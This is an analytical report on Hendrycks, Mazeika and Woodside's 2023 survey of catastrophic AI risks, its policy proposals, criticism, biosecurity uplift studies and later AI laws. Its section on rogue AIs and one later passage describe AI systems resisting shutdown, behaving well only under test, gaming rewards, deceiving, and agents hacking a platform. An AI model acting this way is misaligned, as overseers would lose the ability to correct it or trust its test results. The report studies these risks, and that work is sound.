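# Policy recommendations in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023)

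## The paper and the dangers it addressed, spring 2023

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, came out in June 2023. It surveys how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on a vast scale and proposes ways to prevent it. The survey sorts the dangers by cause, and most of its proposals to governments and AI companies follow from that sorting.

All three authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in 2022. The center does safety research, trains new researchers and advocates for safety standards, according to its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. Hendrycks, the director, finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, and machine-learning researchers knew him mainly for technical work such as MMLU, an exam-style test for language models. Mantas Mazeika studies how AI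 systems hold up under attack and how to measure what they can do. In 2026 he joined the panel of 60 experts that advises the European Union's AI Office, according to the center's *CAIS Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Thomas Woodside, a Yale computer science graduate, later took a fellowship at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, according to his CSET profile, *Thomas Woodside*.

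Shortly before the paper, on May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signers named in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for their work on neural networks. No leader at Meta signed. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that the statement was short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open the discussion. The center's announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the same hope in terms of the Overton window,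 the range of opinions that people can hold in public without seeming extreme.

The statement deliberately recommended no actions. Hendrycks told the New York Times reporter Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that the center wanted signatures from people who disagreed about remedies, and that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The paper, which followed weeks later, was more or less that menu, and its October 2023 version has 24 suggestions under their own headings.

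According to a footnote on the first page, the paper is for a wide audience, unlike most of the group's writing, which is for researchers who run experiments on AI systems. It uses pictures, short stories and a simplified style. Policymakers are part of that audience, since only legislatures and governments could carry out much of what the paper recommends. In keeping with its style, the paper relies on vivid historical cases and gives few estimates. The cases are better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how likely it is with AI.

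### Four sources, four kinds of cause

The extinction statement concerned one outcome. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" covers a wider range of disasters and distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones. A catastrophic risk is a risk of devastating harm to vast numbers of people. An existential risk is a risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or permanent tyranny. An engineered pandemic that killed 50 million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

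"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" divides the risks by cause, citing a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Malicious use has an intentional cause, because somebody wants to do harm. The AI race has a structural cause, because competition pushes companies and countries into choices that none of them likes. Organizational risks have an accidental cause. The danger from rogue AIs, meaning systems that pursue goals against human interests, has an internal cause, because it comes from the workings of the system itself.

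These categories would overlap in real disasters. A company that rushes, skimps on security and has its model stolen fits three of them. Dividing risks by cause is still useful for choosing remedies, because checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist but does nothing about a bug.

### One reckless actor is enough

In 1995 the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo, which aimed to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. In the paper's chapter on malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI will supply the skill that such groups lack. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They reason that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over, and that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows in proportion to it.

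The proportionality is an assumption that holds only if the newcomers are as likely as today's trained biologists to want a pandemic, and as able to do the laboratory work. Newcomers could be more likely to want one, since trained biologists have careers to lose, and the risk would then be higher than the assumption implies. They could also be less able to do the work, which would make the risk lower. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" does not measure either difference.

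The paper's argument about recklessness is stronger, and it doesn't assume that anyone means harm. Suppose that many research groups have a model that could speed up medicine but could also help someone build a weapon. Most think it is too dangerous to release, but if one group disagrees and publishes it, the least cautious group has decided for everyone. To use invented numbers, suppose there are 20 groups, each with an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. That leaves about a 64 percent chance of at least one mistaken release, even though each group is right 95 percent of the time.

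Nobody can recall a published model, because copies spread, so the paper's remedies for malicious use apply to every developer and take effect before release. Good conduct by most companies offers little protection if even one releases a dangerous model.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside want a balance between wide access and tight control, which is harder to write into law than either extreme. They warn that if governments responded to the threat with mass surveillance and kept AI in the hands of a trusted few, those few could use it to entrench themselves, perhaps permanently. That would be an existential catastrophe by the paper's definition.

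### Why rivals cut corners

The second source of risk is competition. A company that tests its systems thoroughly gets to market later than a rival that skips the tests. Even managers who would prefer to be careful may feel that they have to skip tests too. The paper has no formal model of this, but a small game with payoffs made up for this report shows the mechanism.

Two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or hasty. A's payoff comes first, and higher payoffs are better.

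| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for care and 4 for haste. If B is hasty, A gets 0 for care and 1 for haste. Haste is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both are hasty and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

Goodwill does not solve this problem, because if A alone is careful, its payoff drops from 1 to 0 and B's rises to 4. A mutual promise is also shaky, since each company gains by breaking it. Changing the payoffs does work, because if a fine or other penalty takes more than 1 from a hasty company, care becomes the better choice whatever its rival does. This is the argument for enforced common rules, and it applies to countries too. One limitation of the game is that the companies choose only once. Real rivals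 meet again and can punish a broken promise later, which sometimes keeps cooperation going without a regulator.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite industrial history as evidence that competition works this way. Ford, under pressure from imported cars, planned to develop its Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, competing with Airbus, put a new flight-control system into an airliner without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. They also cite an example from AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit structure in 2019 to raise money to compete with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later also came to see commercial products as necessary.

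These cases were chosen because something went wrong, or at least went the way the argument predicts. Commercial aviation as a whole is fiercely competitive and strictly regulated, and it has a very good safety record. That weakens any claim that rivalry must end in disaster, but it tends to support the paper's call for regulation.

The payoffs in the table also assume that the winner of a race survives to enjoy the prize. But leaders might race even if haste could kill everyone, and "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" gives a hypothetical military example. Leaders who believed that handing weapons over to AI carried a 10 percent chance of a loss of control ending in extinction, and that holding back meant a 99 percent chance of losing a war, might hand the weapons over. Even if automation removed the danger of defeat altogether, this gamble would make sense only to a leader who thought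 extinction less than about ten times as bad as losing (0.99 divided by 0.10). Someone who cared about all of humanity and its future would put the ratio far higher, but a government that expects to be destroyed in a defeat might not.

Hendrycks and colleagues give this source of risk more weight than the others. They think that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely cause will be that countries and companies failed to work together to end the race. This remains an informed opinion, because they give no probability for it and do not compare the four sources by a common measure. Some researchers still had a similar worry in September 2026, when Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried about...*, reported for NPR that they thought the industry was racing too fast while safety measures lagged. The report followed an incident in which AI agents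 from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

### Accidents without a race

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" argues that accidents would still happen even if governments stopped the AI race. Its examples come from projects under little competitive pressure. The space race had largely died down by January 1986, when the Challenger space shuttle broke apart and killed its crew. Chernobyl was a state-run power station. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people.

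The theory behind this comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that accidents are normal in a sufficiently complex system, meaning that the design itself makes them inevitable. The parts interact in ways that nobody can fully plan for, and small faults combine. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for example, a maintenance tag hung over the lights that showed the position of certain valves, so the operators failed to notice that a critical valve was closed.

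In an example from AI, researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. While cleaning up the code, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The model learned to produce the text it should have avoided, and the training ran overnight before anyone stopped it.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" balances Perrow's argument with research on high reliability organizations, which run hazardous systems for long periods with very few serious accidents. Perrow's argument alone would leave an organization little to do except give up the technology. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are standard examples of high reliability organizations. Their staff are preoccupied with failure, so they report small mistakes, study near misses and rehearse for surprises. Together, the two bodies of work suggest that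 companies should expect accidents, try to have fewer of them, and above all keep a small one from growing into a catastrophe. The paper therefore emphasizes safety culture, the shared habits that make safety an organization's goal and let staff raise concerns without fear. It also emphasizes using several imperfect safeguards together so that one covers the gaps of another.

It is uncertain how well the lesson transfers to AI, and "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" acknowledges that these practices are no panacea. Nobody has a theory of the large neural networks behind modern AI comparable to engineers' understanding of reactor physics, and a crew cannot easily rehearse for a failure that no one can describe.

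### Systems that may resist correction

The fourth source of risk is that a capable AI system might try to outwit the people who contain it, which reactors and viruses do not do. The argument starts with the difficulty of stating a goal exactly. OpenAI researchers once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which were only a stand-in for what they wanted. The system maximized its score by staying in one spot and hitting the same three targets over and over, crashing and catching fire along the way, and it never finished the race.

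When a toy boat's reward is wrong, somebody notices and corrects it. The second step in the argument is why correction might fail. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off. Staying switched on is therefore useful for this task and for almost any other. A system that had the wrong goal and could plan well enough would have a reason to prevent its own correction, even without hostility or a fear of death.

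An AI system might also have a reason to hide the problem. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered emissions only under laboratory test conditions, and an AI system that could recognize a safety test might likewise behave well only during the test. A clean test record would then be weaker evidence of safety than it is for a bridge or a brake pad, which cannot detect a test. Developers should therefore have to make a positive case that a system is safe, and the means of shutting it down should be in place before they are needed.

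This is the least certain of the four arguments, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They call its mechanisms more speculative than those in the earlier chapters and its main premises "plausible but not certain." They support the early steps well with examples of real AI systems that exploited loopholes, pursued useful intermediate goals, and used deception in a board game, but they give no example of a system that fought its own shutdown.

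### The case for broad measures

Work on existential risk from AI had mostly meant technical research on controlling AI systems. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" calls such work targeted and argues that broad measures were now needed as well. These are the laws, institutions and company practices that make up most of its recommendations. Its main reason is that the four sources of risk can make one another worse. For example, a race could lead a company to spend less on security, a thief could then steal its model, and a terrorist could get hold of a copy. Better control techniques would not prevent this. In the two-company game, a company in a hurry also has a reason to skip any technique that slows it down, however good the technique is.

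"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also argues that smaller harms matter for the larger ones. A society that gets used to disinformation, cyberattacks and concentrated power may drift into danger without choosing to, and in 2023 the public was increasingly willing to act on such problems. This is plausible, but it is the loosest part of the case, because almost any sensible AI policy could qualify as an indirect defense against extinction. Hendrycks had told Roose that a long list dilutes the message, and it can also spread effort too thin. The paper does not say which broad measures would reduce existential risk the most. It does say that controlling rogue AIs requires a greater share of technical work than the other three problems, though two of its four suggestions for that problem are an international agreement and a change in liability law.

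## Reception and criticism, from June 2023

The first press stories about the paper described its four dangers but included very little about how to address them. FOX6's *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* (2023), which came from Fox News Digital, covers bioweapons, autonomous weapons, nuclear accidents and runaway machines at length, but gives only about one sentence of remedies for each source of risk. The Decoder's *The four categories of catastrophic AI risks* (2023) mentions that the paper includes practical suggestions but names none. This emphasis was partly Hendrycks's doing, since he described the paper to Fox as a survey of risks. He hoped it would help "government leaders looking to learn about AI's impacts."

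The most important critics of the proposals were mostly responding to other people's work. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside share many of their ideas with other groups, so an argument against restricting open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) also counts against their version. But critics who weren't reviewing their paper can miss qualifications it made.

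### An hour in a classroom

*Propaganda or Science*, a late 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, is a partial exception. It mainly criticizes a paper on open-weight models from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, but also quotes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. The post's author traced the citations on biological weapons and found that a surprising number led back to a single study, which Hendrycks and colleagues also cite.

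*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one hour of a course at MIT. Three groups of three or four people without graduate training in science asked GPT-4 and other chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. The chatbots mostly answered without resistance. They named four viruses that experts already count among the most threatening, explained in outline how scientists obtain them, and pointed to published laboratory protocols. The authors concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as somebody credibly identified them. However, they called their method "a qualitative classroom exercise" and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

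No group in the classroom exercise tried the same task with only a search engine. *Propaganda or Science* treats this as a fatal flaw and sets two tests for any such study, neither of which the exercise met. The study should check whether the chatbot gives people something they could not easily get from the web or a textbook, and whether missing information is what stops them. Physics textbooks don't give anyone an atomic bomb, because the hard part is getting the uranium. Similarly, if the hard part of a bioweapon is the laboratory work, a chatbot removes only a small part of the difficulty.

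Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on the study for more than it supports. They cite it for the claim that systems like ChatGPT can give "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens, but the students had only one classroom hour and no time to ask for such instructions. The chatbots supplied links to scientific literature that contained them. The study is also the only citation for one of the paper's remedies, which is to remove biological data from the material used to train general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Soice and colleagues estimated that removing less than 1 percent of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk, but they called this a preliminary assessment and trained no model to check it.

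A follow-up study by a team that overlapped with the first gave people with some biology training an open-weight model without its safeguards, and it also lacked a search-only group. A co-author replied to the forum post, conceding that a search comparison would have made the work more rigorous and that the results did not show that the open-weight models of the time raised the risk from non-experts. The co-author still made that claim about future models, arguing that a good chatbot works like a cheap expert tutor and that anyone who expects AI to speed up drug research should expect it to speed up weapons research too. The critic replied that most laboratory questions sound innocent, so an attacker could ask a company's closed model just as well.

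After that concession, the case for restricting open-weight models in 2023 depended on a forecast. A forecast can justify a rule if the rule responds to new evidence. The paper proposes a rule that partly does, because it would let a developer publish a model after showing that the risk of catastrophe is minimal. But the developer would have to prove that a serious risk is absent, and in 2023 there was no agreed test for that.

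### Trials with a comparison group

Researchers have since run the missing comparison, and the answer depends on whether people work at a computer or at a laboratory bench.

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. Those with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The chatbots often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using them to their full potential.

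One finding counts against structured access, the paper's preferred alternative to open release, in which people can use a model only through a service that its provider controls. The main models in this study, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were offered this way, yet 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dangerous uses, despite the safeguards. Provider control in mid-2025 evidently did not reliably keep such information from users. Structured access still has one advantage over open release, because a provider can tighten a service after finding a gap in its safeguards but cannot recall a published model.

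The laboratory results are much less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 participants tried three core tasks leading up to the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. This shows no sign that AI helped, but it is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because there were only nine successes. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Among people who stayed for the whole study, 79.7 percent of those with AI grew cells, against 62.5 percent of the others. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance.

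Bad advice from the chatbots may explain the trial's result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), they reported that the models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If so, the trial understates how much newer models could help a novice, though the novice would still have to turn correct advice into a successful experiment. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this on long laboratory experience rather than a trial.

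Much of the worrying evidence comes from SecureBio, which employed some of the researchers behind the classroom exercise and the computer study, as well as those behind the two 2026 essays. *Propaganda or Science* adds that Open Philanthropy had funded both SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. A shared funder doesn't make a result wrong, and the comparison groups in the newer studies protect against bias better than a variety of donors would. A fair reading at the end of 2026 is that the paper's concern about biology went beyond its evidence, that later evidence has supported the part about knowledge, and that the part about laboratory work remains unresolved.

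### What fifty-one experts agreed on

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend know-your-customer screening (checking who customers are before giving them access) and cite a survey from the weeks before their paper. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts and got 51 replies, about half from people at AI companies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The experts rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build it should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Many of the statements resemble proposals in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.

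| Practice for AI companies | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Have adversarial testers look for dangers ("red teaming") | 1.8 |
| Put a significant fraction of employees on safety | 1.7 |
| Screen customers | 1.4 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
| Avoid unsafe open-sourcing | 1.3 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 0.6 |

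No survey respondents disagreed with customer screening. About seven people (13.7 percent) disagreed with the item on unsafe open-sourcing, one of the highest rates of disagreement in the survey.

The average rating across all 50 statements was 1.39, but such broad agreement calls for some caution. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the average, and they acknowledge that their list of experts leaned toward people they knew and people who already worked on the subject. The statement on safety staff, for example, refers to "a significant fraction," which almost anyone can endorse. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" recommends at least 30 percent of research scientists, and the survey did not measure how many of the 51 respondents would support that figure. The survey also covered only what companies should do, so it provides no support for the more contested proposals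 that need governments, such as liability law, a joint international project to develop advanced AI, or an off-switch that countries would share.

The evidence for chief risk officers, the senior executives who would manage an AI company's risks, has a different weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the post can reduce risk and cite a 2022 study by Huashan Li and colleagues in the *Journal of Operations Management*, which examines how such appointments affect operational efficiency and firm risk, meaning risk to the company itself. A catastrophe from AI would fall mostly on outsiders, so an officer who protected shareholders well could still approve a model whose worst-case harm the company would never have to pay for. The post would do more good alongside a law that made the company liable for harm to the public. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to know that creating the post is not enough,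 because one of their short stories features a chief risk officer who resigns after the other executives repeatedly overrule him or her.

### Challenger and the eight zeros

The paper's account of the Challenger disaster needs correcting. Hendrycks and colleagues count it among accidents that happened without competitive pressure, but a few pages later they blame a culture of "maintaining the pace of launches." The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, devoted a chapter of its report to pressure from the flight schedule. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990 and was already overstretched. It was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for customers who wanted satellites launched.

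The Soviet anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is also an odd example of an accident without rivalry, since it came from a military laboratory during the Cold War. That leaves Chernobyl as the paper's clearest case, so the claim that accidents would continue without a race has less historical support than it appears to have. The proposals for safety culture still hold up well enough. The Challenger disaster suggests that an organization can set itself dangerous deadlines long after its main rival has faded, and staff who feel free to object are one of the few defenses against that.

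The other example is the paper's statement that Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, "disclosed" that the US Air Force had once set the codes for unlocking its intercontinental missiles to "00000000." The source is a 2014 article by Dan Lamothe headlined "Air Force Swears: Our Nuke Launch Code Was Never '00000000'." Blair may have been right, since he had worked with the missiles and the Air Force had an obvious motive for denial. None of the paper's recommendations depends on the claim, but the text presents it as settled, and only readers who check the reference list will learn that it is disputed.

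### Fewer hands on the technology

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that restricting access to AI creates a danger by concentrating power. They would ideally have a "democratically accountable body" control any extremely dangerous systems, but they do not say who would choose its members or could dismiss them.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against nonproliferation policies in general. They say restrictions concentrate power and make society brittle, because safety then depends on a few gatekeepers never failing. They would rather build resilience, meaning defenses that work no matter who has the technology.

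The paper also recommends resilience, which partly answers this criticism. It calls for wastewater monitoring to detect new pathogens, ultraviolet light to disinfect the air, and better protective equipment. The main disagreement is over whether such defenses can keep up with attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think biology favors the attacker, and they point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its detection. If they are right, resilience alone would come too late for the worst attacks, and restriction would give defenders more time to prepare. If AI helps defenders about as much as attackers, restriction would mainly deprive the public of useful tools. The bench trial cannot settle this because it tested novices rather than defenses.

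Liability can concentrate power too. The follow-up pandemic study called for developers to insure against catastrophe, and *Propaganda or Science* replied that a similar rule in 1995 would have stopped the release of 99.9 percent of open-source software. The figure is rhetorical, but an insurance requirement would favor large companies, which can buy policies that volunteer projects cannot. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless, would have the same effect. The *Overview* mentions it as an option partly because it would push companies to buy insurance. A threshold exempting small or weak models would reduce the problem, but the *Overview* doesn't propose one.

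### Today's harms

Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. Hendrycks and colleagues reply, in the FAQ at the end of the paper, that society can address both problems at once, just as it studies several diseases at once. They also repeat their argument that smaller harms can contribute to larger ones.

The comparison with diseases is weak, since medical researchers routinely compete for the same budgets. A better reply is that some of the proposals would also address present harms. The paper asks companies to document where their training data comes from, using a method that Timnit Gebru and colleagues developed to improve datasets in ordinary use. Audits and liability would also help people already harmed by AI, such as patients whom a biased medical algorithm has passed over. An international off-switch would not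 help them. The objection therefore applies to some proposals but hardly at all to others, and a legislature with limited time could reasonably start with those that address both present and catastrophic risks.

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also argues for starting safety work early, because about 75 percent of the decisions that matter most for a system's safety come early in its development. The figure comes from a 1984 report on buying military aircraft. It is a sensible rule of thumb for aircraft, whose design is expensive to change once production starts, but a company can retrain or withdraw an AI model far more easily than an air force can rebuild a fleet.

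### A switch that rivals would share

The paper's most ambitious ideas are a shared means of rapidly deactivating AI systems worldwide and a single international project to develop advanced AI. Both need cooperation among governments that distrust one another, including those of the United States and China. The idea of a shutdown mechanism had opponents from the start. The FOX6 story linked to an AI foundation's warning that a "kill switch" would make humanity less safe.

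Hendrycks and colleagues rely on verification to make up for a lack of trust. Advanced AI needs specialized chips, which they think governments could track much as they track uranium, and few builders can afford the largest systems. This is a reasonable answer for new systems but a weaker one for existing systems, because an agreement between governments would not solve three problems described in the paper's FAQ: people may come to depend on AI too heavily to turn it off, enthusiasts would resist, and nobody would have an off-switch for systems in criminal hands.

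The paper calls the shutdown switch "symmetric" but doesn't specify whether everyone who shares it must agree to use it or whether any one of them can use it alone. Suppose three powers share it. If all must agree, and each would independently do so in 90 percent of real emergencies, the switch works in only 73 percent of them (0.9^3). If any one can press it alone, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake or as blackmail, the chance of a needless worldwide shutdown is about 14 percent a year (1 − 0.95^3). Making the switch harder to abuse therefore makes it less likely to work when people need it.

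"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" models its proposed joint AI project on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's members do not expect to lose a war if another member makes a discovery in particle physics first, so nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. The Soviet Union rejected the terms of the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. A joint project would also put the most powerful AI systems under one management, and the paper does not explain how the member governments would stop one of them or the project's directors from taking it over.

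## The proposals in law and practice, 2024 to 2026

California came closest to turning the paper's list into law. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener with clauses on safety plans, shutdown, audits, customer checks and liability. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, was a co-sponsor, according to a press release from Wiener's office. In California a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. The center therefore worked for these measures, but many other people were proposing similar ones, and the sponsorship doesn't show that any clause came from the 2023 paper.

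### SB 1047, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. That threshold, which the paper did not include, would have exempted most volunteer projects and small companies.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against sophisticated hackers and build a way to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have banned release if an unreasonable risk remained. This resembles the paper's proposal for an "affirmative demonstration of safety," which would require developers to show that a system is safe before proceeding. But under the bill,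 the developer would have judged its own evidence without needing anyone's permission, and the attorney general would have had to prove a violation in court.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. *Propaganda or Science* had called for much the same test in studies of biological risk.

The shutdown clause was much narrower than the international off-switch the paper proposed. It covered only models under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to copies that others had downloaded or stolen. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

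"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes customer screening for people who use dangerous models, whereas SB 1047 would have applied it to people who rent computing clusters. Operators of large clusters would have recorded who a customer was, how the customer paid and whether the customer planned to train a covered model. A cluster would have counted as large if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations take about 12 days. Training takes longer in practice because clusters run below their theoretical maximum, but the rule was aimed at clusters that could finish in weeks or months.

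SB 1047 was stricter about audits than the paper, which recommends an internal audit team and outside testers. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted report. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, including corporate officers. In the paper's story, a chief risk officer resigns but stays silent because of a non-disparagement agreement. SB 1047 would have barred companies from using such agreements to keep safety concerns from the attorney general.

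The bill required reasonable care, a weaker standard than the strict liability that the paper offers as an example. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million. A lead in the AI market could easily be worth more than $100 million, so the penalty alone might not have deterred developers from rushing. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which might have been the bigger deterrent.

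A court could consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than its rivals', which could have undercut the standard of care. If all the developers skipped the same precautions, each one's protocol would look normal.

### The veto

Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Open-weight models were an obvious difficulty because the developer's duties extended to copies and to many versions that other people had modified, and a company cannot supervise what strangers do with a model it has published. Supporters would answer that this is why the company should take care before publishing.

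Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

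The bill partly addressed the point about size, since a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the $100 million minimum was fixed in the text, apart from inflation, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have been exempt however low the agency set the computing threshold. Newsom was right about that gap, but it is an odd reason for vetoing the whole bill, because the veto left the largest models free of these duties too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe the explanation, and pointed out that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. He suspected the reasons were industry lobbying, worry about innovation and presidential ambitions.

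Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble," because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing.

### What survived

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53. He signed it exactly a year after the veto, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* (2025).

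Thomas Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, one of the three sponsors of this law listed in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A July 2025 press release by another sponsor, Encode AI (2025), quotes him in support of the bill and lists Calvin in a new job, as Encode's general counsel. The center's Action Fund was not a sponsor. These documents do not show which clauses Woodside influenced.

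SB 53 has no shutdown clause, no yearly outside audit, no screening of computing customers and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Late amendments weakened it further. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Developers with revenue below $500 million got lighter duties. For a company above that threshold, the maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

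Two of the amendments are relevant to the paper's ideas about safety culture. One narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, although high reliability organizations learn a great deal from near misses. The other exempted the risk assessments of models used only inside a company from public disclosure. The state receives summaries but keeps them confidential.

Woodside praised the experts' report for showing a growing consensus on the importance of transparency. The report also warned that "Transparency alone is insufficient," a line ARI quoted in its advocacy paper *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Publishing a safety plan lets outsiders see whether a company follows it, but does little about a weak plan.

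New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The legislature's original version also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban.

The European Union went further with its AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. All developers of these models must publish a summary of the training data, which is close to the paper's proposal on data documentation. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue. Mazeika joined the EU's advisory panel only after the law was written.

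### Sabotage in place of trust

While these laws were taking shape, Hendrycks changed his mind about how countries could avoid a race. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival alone build AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, because the rival might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else.

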